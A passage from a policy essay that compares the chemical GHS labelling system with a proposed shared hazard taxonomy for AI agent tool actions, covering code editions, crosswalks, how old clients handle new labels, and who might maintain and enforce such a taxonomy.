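| Never reuse a retired code | An old label and a new one have the same code but different meanings |
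| State the edition on every label | A client reads a blank as "no hazard" when the class did not yet exist |
| Publish a crosswalk with every edition | Each vendor writes its own translation, and the translations differ |
| Treat unknown values cautiously | A client skips a warning because it does not recognise it |

A code should permanently identify a category without ranking it. GHS category numbers also rank severity, so merging two categories can force the rest to be renumbered. If the code is only a name, each published edition can list the order of severity separately and insert a new grade between two old ones without changing any codes.

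A change in meaning should produce a new code, even if the name stays the same. The GHS experts used new codes, P316 to P319, for the new medical advice, so a reader who finds P310 on an old drum can still look up what it meant. OpenAI, however, narrowed the definition of the open-world hint after April 2026 and kept the same name, so a reader can't tell from the label which definition a value of "true" follows.

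**Stated editions.** An MCP revision date shows which version of the protocol the software uses, but not which definition of "destructive" the toolmaker had read when filling in the hint. The edition of the taxonomy therefore needs its own field.

Each crosswalk entry should record whether the translation is exact and, if not, whether the old term was broader or narrower than the new one. Some terms will have no translation. For example, an explosive's old division may not be enough to determine its new category, in which case the entry should be "classify again".

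Asking the user about every unfamiliar label is safe at first, but becomes less safe over time because people approve more dangerous commands after seeing many prompts. Adding a class for a mild hazard could make every older client interrupt its users more often. The crosswalk can limit these extra prompts by giving each new code a fallback that older clients understand. The edition's publisher should choose the fallback, because a careless or dishonest toolmaker could map a dangerous code to a harmless one.

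Publishers can also limit the work by adding classes more often than they change existing ones. A new class leaves existing labels correct, so publishers could add classes every year. Changing a cut-off can make thousands of existing labels wrong, and several such changes are easier to handle together than one at a time. The EU evidently decided this when it adopted part of the eleventh edition early.

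### An old client meets a new label

An invented example shows how the rules work together. Edition 1 of a taxonomy has code D11 for permanent data loss and D12 for recoverable data loss. Edition 2 retires D12 and splits it into D13, for data that an administrator can restore, and D14, for data that the user can restore. It also adds class C21 for tools that can return private data.

A customer-service tool called `archive_case` returns a customer's file and then removes it from the live system. An administrator can restore the file within seven days. The tool's label lists Edition 2, D13 and C21.

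The client was built for Edition 1. It asks the user before any D11 call and runs D12 calls without asking. It proceeds as follows:

1. It reads the edition number and finds that the label is newer than its own list. The unfamiliar codes are therefore probably new terms, not typing errors, and it tries to download the crosswalk.
2. The crosswalk translates D13 to D12. The match is safe in this direction because everything in D13 was in D12 before the split. By itself, this code would let the call run without a prompt.
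3. C21 has no older equivalent. The crosswalk instead gives a response that an Edition 1 client can carry out, which is to ask before every later call in the session that could send data out.

If the download fails, the client has to rely on caution alone. The letter D shows that the first code concerns loss of data, so the client treats it as D11 and asks the user. It can't interpret C21 at all. Asking the user once before the call would not help much, because the harm would come later, when the agent emailed the customer's file to someone. For an unknown class, the client therefore needs to stay cautious for the rest of the session. The prompt could say that the tool has a warning this version of the application can't read.

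The result would be worse if the publisher had reused D12 to mean "an administrator can restore it". The client would recognise the code, apply the old meaning and perhaps display a message that the file was easy to get back. No error would appear, so nobody would know to download a crosswalk.

The opposite case, a new client with an old label, is likely to be more common, because toolmakers have little reason to revisit a tool that works. An Edition 1 label with D12 could mean D13 or D14 in the new edition, so the client should assume D13, the more severe, until someone reclassifies the tool. The same label has no entry for private data because Edition 1 did not cover it. The client can tell this from the edition number, and should assume that the tool may return private data. Without the edition number, the client could read the blank as "no" and let the agent email the data without approval.

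Clients can't make this allowance forever without interrupting people needlessly. The EU faced the same problem with stock that had no endocrine warning because the class was new. It gave suppliers of existing substances 18 months longer to add the warning than suppliers of new ones. A tool directory could set a similar deadline, then stop accepting labels from the old edition.

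## Who maintains the taxonomy, and why vendors would adopt it

A deadline for old labels works only if someone has the authority to set it. For chemicals, international organisations set up a temporary group to negotiate the GHS, and the United Nations created a permanent one to maintain it. Nobody has taken on either job for agent actions, although several bodies have done parts of the work.

### Negotiating the GHS

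When the work began, no international organisation covered all of chemical classification and labelling. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, studied what harmonisation would involve. A coordinating group then managed the project by consensus, with members from governments, industry and workers' organisations. According to UNITAR, the technical work went to three bodies:

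- **Physical hazards:** the UN committee on transporting dangerous goods, in cooperation with the ILO.
- **Health and environmental hazards, and mixtures:** the OECD, which already wrote guidelines for testing chemicals.
- **Labels and data sheets:** the ILO, which had long experience with both.

Toxicologists could therefore discuss lethal doses without waiting for transport officials to agree on explosives.

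The coordinating group also wrote six guiding principles. The right-hand column is an interpretation.

| Principle | What it settled in advance |
|---|---|
| "Protection will not be reduced" | Negotiators could not reach agreement by adopting the laxest existing rule |
| Classification by intrinsic properties | They did not have to agree on exposure or acceptable risk |
| All types of chemicals covered | No industry could ask to be left out altogether |
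| "All systems will have to be changed" | No government could expect the others to copy its rules |
| All stakeholders involved | Companies and workers had a say before the text was final |
| Comprehensibility | A technically correct label was not enough if readers misunderstood it |

The principles on protection and on changing every system probably pushed the criteria towards the strict end, since negotiators could add a warning more easily than remove one. Optional building blocks eased some of this pressure because regulators could leave out mild categories they had never used.

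Agent vendors could adopt "All systems will have to be changed" almost as it stands. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) each define "destructive" differently, and talks would stall if everyone expected to keep their own wording.

For agents, "protection will not be reduced" should mean that users suffer no more harm than before, which may sometimes require removing a prompt. If it meant that no product could lose a warning, vendors would have to combine all their definitions, and both emailing an outsider and moving a file to the recycle bin would count as destructive. Users would then see more prompts, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that people refuse fewer dangerous commands after seeing many prompts.

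### The permanent sub-committee

The UN's Economic and Social Council created the GHS sub-committee in October 1999, about three years before the system was ready. The GHS therefore had a custodian from the day it was adopted, one whose mandate included guidance on interpreting the criteria. By contrast, the four MCP hints had been in use for about a year before an interest group formed to discuss them.

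The sub-committee looks for consensus, so no government has to accept a text over its objections. This probably helps a voluntary system, but it takes time. The dispute over building blocks lasted more than a year. At the December 2006 session, a group led by Spain wanted the OECD to start work on a class for hazards to life on land. Several delegations said it was not a priority, while others warned that stopping would delay the work by several years. The sub-committee finally agreed to invite the OECD to take it up. Twenty years later, the GHS still has environmental classes only for water and the atmosphere.

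Industry has a strong presence. The United Nations report of the 2006 session lists experts from 23 countries, observers from 10 more, and 15 non-governmental organisations. All 15 are industry bodies rather than trade unions, consumer groups or environmental groups, though the ILO also attended. Trade associations also did some of the drafting. Cefic, which represents the European chemical industry, presented a correspondence group's work on revising three annexes and volunteered to lead another task for the next two years.

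This does not prove that industry captured the process, because government experts made the decisions and told the correspondence group to agree on the scope and audience of the annexes before going further. Companies also know things about their products that officials do not. But whoever writes the first draft has some influence over the result, and an environmental group that doesn't attend can't offer to write one. Attendance has since broadened somewhat, at least in the working groups, where the campaign group HEJSupport followed the 2026 talks on hormone-disrupting chemicals.

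The poorer countries that most needed simple rules were among the least able to argue for them. Nigeria's observer told the 2006 session that countries in UNITAR's pilot projects could not afford to attend over the next two years. Brazil, Cambodia, Gambia, Indonesia, Thailand and the Philippines shared the concern. In preliminary results from a UNITAR questionnaire, 46 of 49 countries had asked for help preparing to adopt the GHS.

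By 2025 the UN itself was short of money. According to The Compliance Center, the seven-month postponement of that December's session delayed a revision of the text on genetic mutations and a correction to inconsistencies in how some flammable liquids are classified. Changes to chemical criteria can usually wait that long, but in the same time a new kind of agent product could reach the market without a label that suits it.

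### How far adoption has reached

Governments have no common schedule for adopting the GHS. Asia-Pacific ministers set a target of 2006 and the World Summit set one of 2008, but many countries were not ready by either date. The UN's 2019 count implies that roughly 70 countries had an operational system, more than a third of them through a single European Union regulation.

The number of countries using the GHS probably understates its reach in trade, since the United States, China, Japan and the European Union all use it for at least some sectors. Adoption by a few large agent vendors could similarly give a shared taxonomy wide reach, because thousands of toolmakers depend on those vendors' clients.

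The 2030 target asks governments to implement the GHS "in all relevant sectors as appropriate for their national circumstances", which gives each considerable freedom to decide what counts. A conference in November 2026 adopted the Global Framework on Chemicals' first indicators of progress on selected targets, according to Eco-Business' *Global chemicals conference adopts measures to track progress*, but Arete News' *Global chemicals pact advances as persistent pollution concerns grow* (2026) called financing and implementation uncertain. At the current pace, full adoption by 2030 looks unlikely.

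### Who could do this for agents

The MCP interest group is the most obvious candidate to maintain the taxonomy, because toolmakers already fill in the hints the group discusses. Its participants include Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and Anthropic. Model Context Protocol notes that these companies build both clients and servers, so they need labels that inform their own users and that other companies' clients will honour.

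But the group can only recommend changes. Under the protocol's rules in *MCP Group Governance and Charter Template* (Soria Parra and Novotny, 2025), working groups produce proposals and code, while interest groups identify problems and gather requirements. A group that maintained a taxonomy would need to be a working group, or a body with more authority. The Model Context Protocol charter also rules out work on labels for stored resources unless it directly affects tools, so another group might have to decide whether a payroll file is confidential.

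**The Agentic AI Foundation** has hosted MCP since December 2025, when the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that manages open-source projects, set up the new foundation (Linux Foundation, 2025). The Agentic AI Foundation's *Working Groups* lists a group on "risk classification and regulatory mapping", which IBM chairs and JPMorgan Chase co-chairs. Other groups cover commerce, and security and privacy. The groups could divide the technical work much as the three chemical bodies did, with payment specialists setting the cut-offs for refunds. The foundation does not seem to have published a risk classification yet.

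The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has come closest to producing a government taxonomy of agent tools. In August 2025, its *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* reported that nobody had yet attempted a comprehensive one. At a workshop in January 2025, about 140 experts had proposed seven ways to organise it, including by a tool's function, access, risk and ease of monitoring.

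NIST then published two sample taxonomies. One sorts tools by whether they help a model perceive, reason or act. The other is a grid of access level (read-only, constrained-write or write) and environment (trusted or untrusted). Neither grades actions by harm. In the grid, a deletion and a refund both count as write access, and reading a payroll file counts as read-only. NIST also encouraged companies to create taxonomies for their own needs, which is useful advice for a single firm but would produce more vocabularies to translate.

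NIST's later work covers related subjects. On its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) page, NIST promises voluntary guidelines and studies of gaps in existing standards. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues a NIST series on how agents prove who they are and what they are allowed to do. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agentic systems, open for comment until 18 December. Like OWASP's Top 10, the draft lists attacks, so a client cannot use it to find out what a tool can do.

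NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announces a report on a meeting of more than 400 people, may be more useful for hazard labels. (NIST now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI".) The report covers harm from unintended actions as well as attacks, and lists the sharing of incident information as future work. If shared incident reports used the same effect classes as tool labels, the taxonomy's maintainers could see which labels had failed to warn anyone.

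The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, has published practices but no classification. Its *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) says a tool's risk depends on what data it can access, what it can change and whether it can communicate outside set boundaries. These three factors would make sensible headings for a label, but the brief gives no criteria for filling them in.

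Formal standards bodies are further from maintaining a shared taxonomy. The joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, the international standards organisations, published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023, but that standard covers how an organisation manages its AI work and has no categories for tool calls. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists American leadership in international standards bodies among NIST's aims, so proposals may follow. Schott's *Taxonomy for Agentic AI Use Cases* (2026) sorts the uses of agents. It is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, but anyone can submit such a draft, and this one expires in January 2027.

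The draft by Hsu and colleagues is still the closest an organised group has come to a list of graded actions, but it covers only financial firms.

### What would make vendors adopt it

Chemical companies had a commercial reason to want the GHS. UNITAR notes that the cost of meeting several countries' labelling rules could keep small firms out of international trade. In a 2006 European Commission public consultation on adopting the system, 97% of responses were in favour. Governments could then compel companies that did not support it to comply.

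A common label saves toolmakers much less work, since meeting two agent vendors' requirements takes little extra effort. Most of the benefit goes to users and to the companies that build clients, so toolmakers will adopt the label only if pressed by someone who can withhold something they want.

App directories already apply this pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic require hints before they list a tool, which is the closest equivalent to a labelling law. The two companies could strengthen this requirement without anyone's permission by pointing to one shared definition. It doesn't cover every tool, because users and firms can still add tools from outside a directory, as the Frontier Model Forum notes.

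Procurement rules would reach some of the rest. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised institutions to comment on NIST's agent work early, before the resulting standards influence purchasing requirements and supervision. The US government's FedRAMP programme has long required cloud services to meet security controls from a NIST catalogue before federal agencies use them. A similar rule could require graded labels on every tool in an agent sold to the government, though none seems to exist yet.

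**Insurance** is a more speculative reason for vendors to adopt the taxonomy. Cyber insurers often ask applicants whether they use multi-factor authentication. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel a policy, alleging that the customer had answered this question incorrectly, and the customer agreed to the cancellation. Insurers could similarly ask whether a firm's AI agents need approval for irreversible actions. They would first need a definition of "irreversible" that both sides accept, and enough claims to show that requiring approval affects losses.

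Current law gives vendors an indirect reason to adopt a shared taxonomy. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which it identifies mainly by their use, such as choosing whom to hire. It does not require hazard labels on individual actions such as `delete_file`. But a company that has to design human oversight needs to know which actions a person should check, and could reasonably demand that information from its suppliers.

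Directory rules seem likely to work first because they already exist and their owners can change them quickly. Procurement could matter more later, since a large buyer can insist on labels from both vendors and toolmakers.

### Vendors or governments as maintainers

Vendors can move faster. The first official MCP extension, which lets tools display interactive screens inside a conversation, launched in January 2026, seven weeks after the Agentic AI Foundation was founded. OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together, and ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's VS Code all adopted it. Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, credits the foundation's neutral governance. Nalley chairs the foundation's board, and some of the work predated the foundation, but the launch was still quick compared with a two-year UN cycle.

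Vendors have been much slower to update the hints, which have not changed since March 2025. Interactive screens gave each company a feature to offer its customers, while a stricter definition of "destructive" would mainly give them more work. Vendor-led maintenance is probably fast only when the change also helps sell the product.

Capture is also a risk. AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are the founding members in the foundation's top tier, Platinum, and each appoints one person to its Technical Committee. The committee decides which projects can join the foundation, and the protocol's maintainers control the protocol's text. Model Context Protocol's *The New MCP Roadmap* names two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, and other 2026 posts identify both as Anthropic staff.

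However, the committee's meetings are open to observers, and none of the seven working-group chairs comes from a founding Platinum member. The foundation had 146 members by February 2026, including the Chinese companies Huawei and Lenovo, and the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) reports that some of the newer members are government organisations. But membership is mostly for organisations, so an individual who maintains a popular file tool, or an office worker whose files an agent deleted, has no obvious representative.

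Antitrust law also constrains competitors who write safety terms together, as the US Supreme Court case *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) shows. A private association's electrical code covered steel conduit, the tubing that protects wires, and a rival firm proposed adding plastic conduit. Steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, where the proposal lost by 394 to 390. The court held that the steel company that appealed was not immune from antitrust liability, even though many governments routinely wrote the code into law.

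Agreeing on what "irreversible" means should carry little antitrust risk if the process is open and the evidence is public, but agreeing on how to respond to irreversible actions is riskier. Anthropic can decide alone to exclude from its directory tools that move money. If the largest vendors made that decision together, a payments company could argue that vendors partnered with its competitors had shut it out. Limiting the shared taxonomy to definitions, and leaving prompts and bans to each vendor, therefore has a legal advantage as well as a practical one.

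Governments could represent people who have no seat at the foundation, and they could make labels compulsory. The US government does not seem to want that role at present. NIST's initiative supports standards that industry writes, and *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that commenters asked mainly for guidance, information-sharing and the promotion of standards. NIST would also be an awkward host for a global vocabulary because its *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" among its aims, which other governments are unlikely to share. A UN body would have wider legitimacy, but the record of the GHS suggests that the work would take many years and its budget would be uncertain.

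Vendors seem better placed to maintain the definitions for now, preferably through an MCP working group with reserved places for small toolmakers and user organisations. Government agencies could test whether labels are accurate, collect incident reports and pay for independent experts to attend the group's meetings, because vendors have less reason to do these things well.

This arrangement would become harder to maintain once buyers or regulators began to rely on the labels. If a procurement rule barred tools in the most severe category, vendors would have a reason to narrow that category in the next edition. Chemical companies already complain of the opposite problem, that a new EU hazard class can automatically trigger restrictions in other laws. A rule that cites a dated edition of the taxonomy avoids both problems, because later changes have no legal effect until the government has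 reviewed them.
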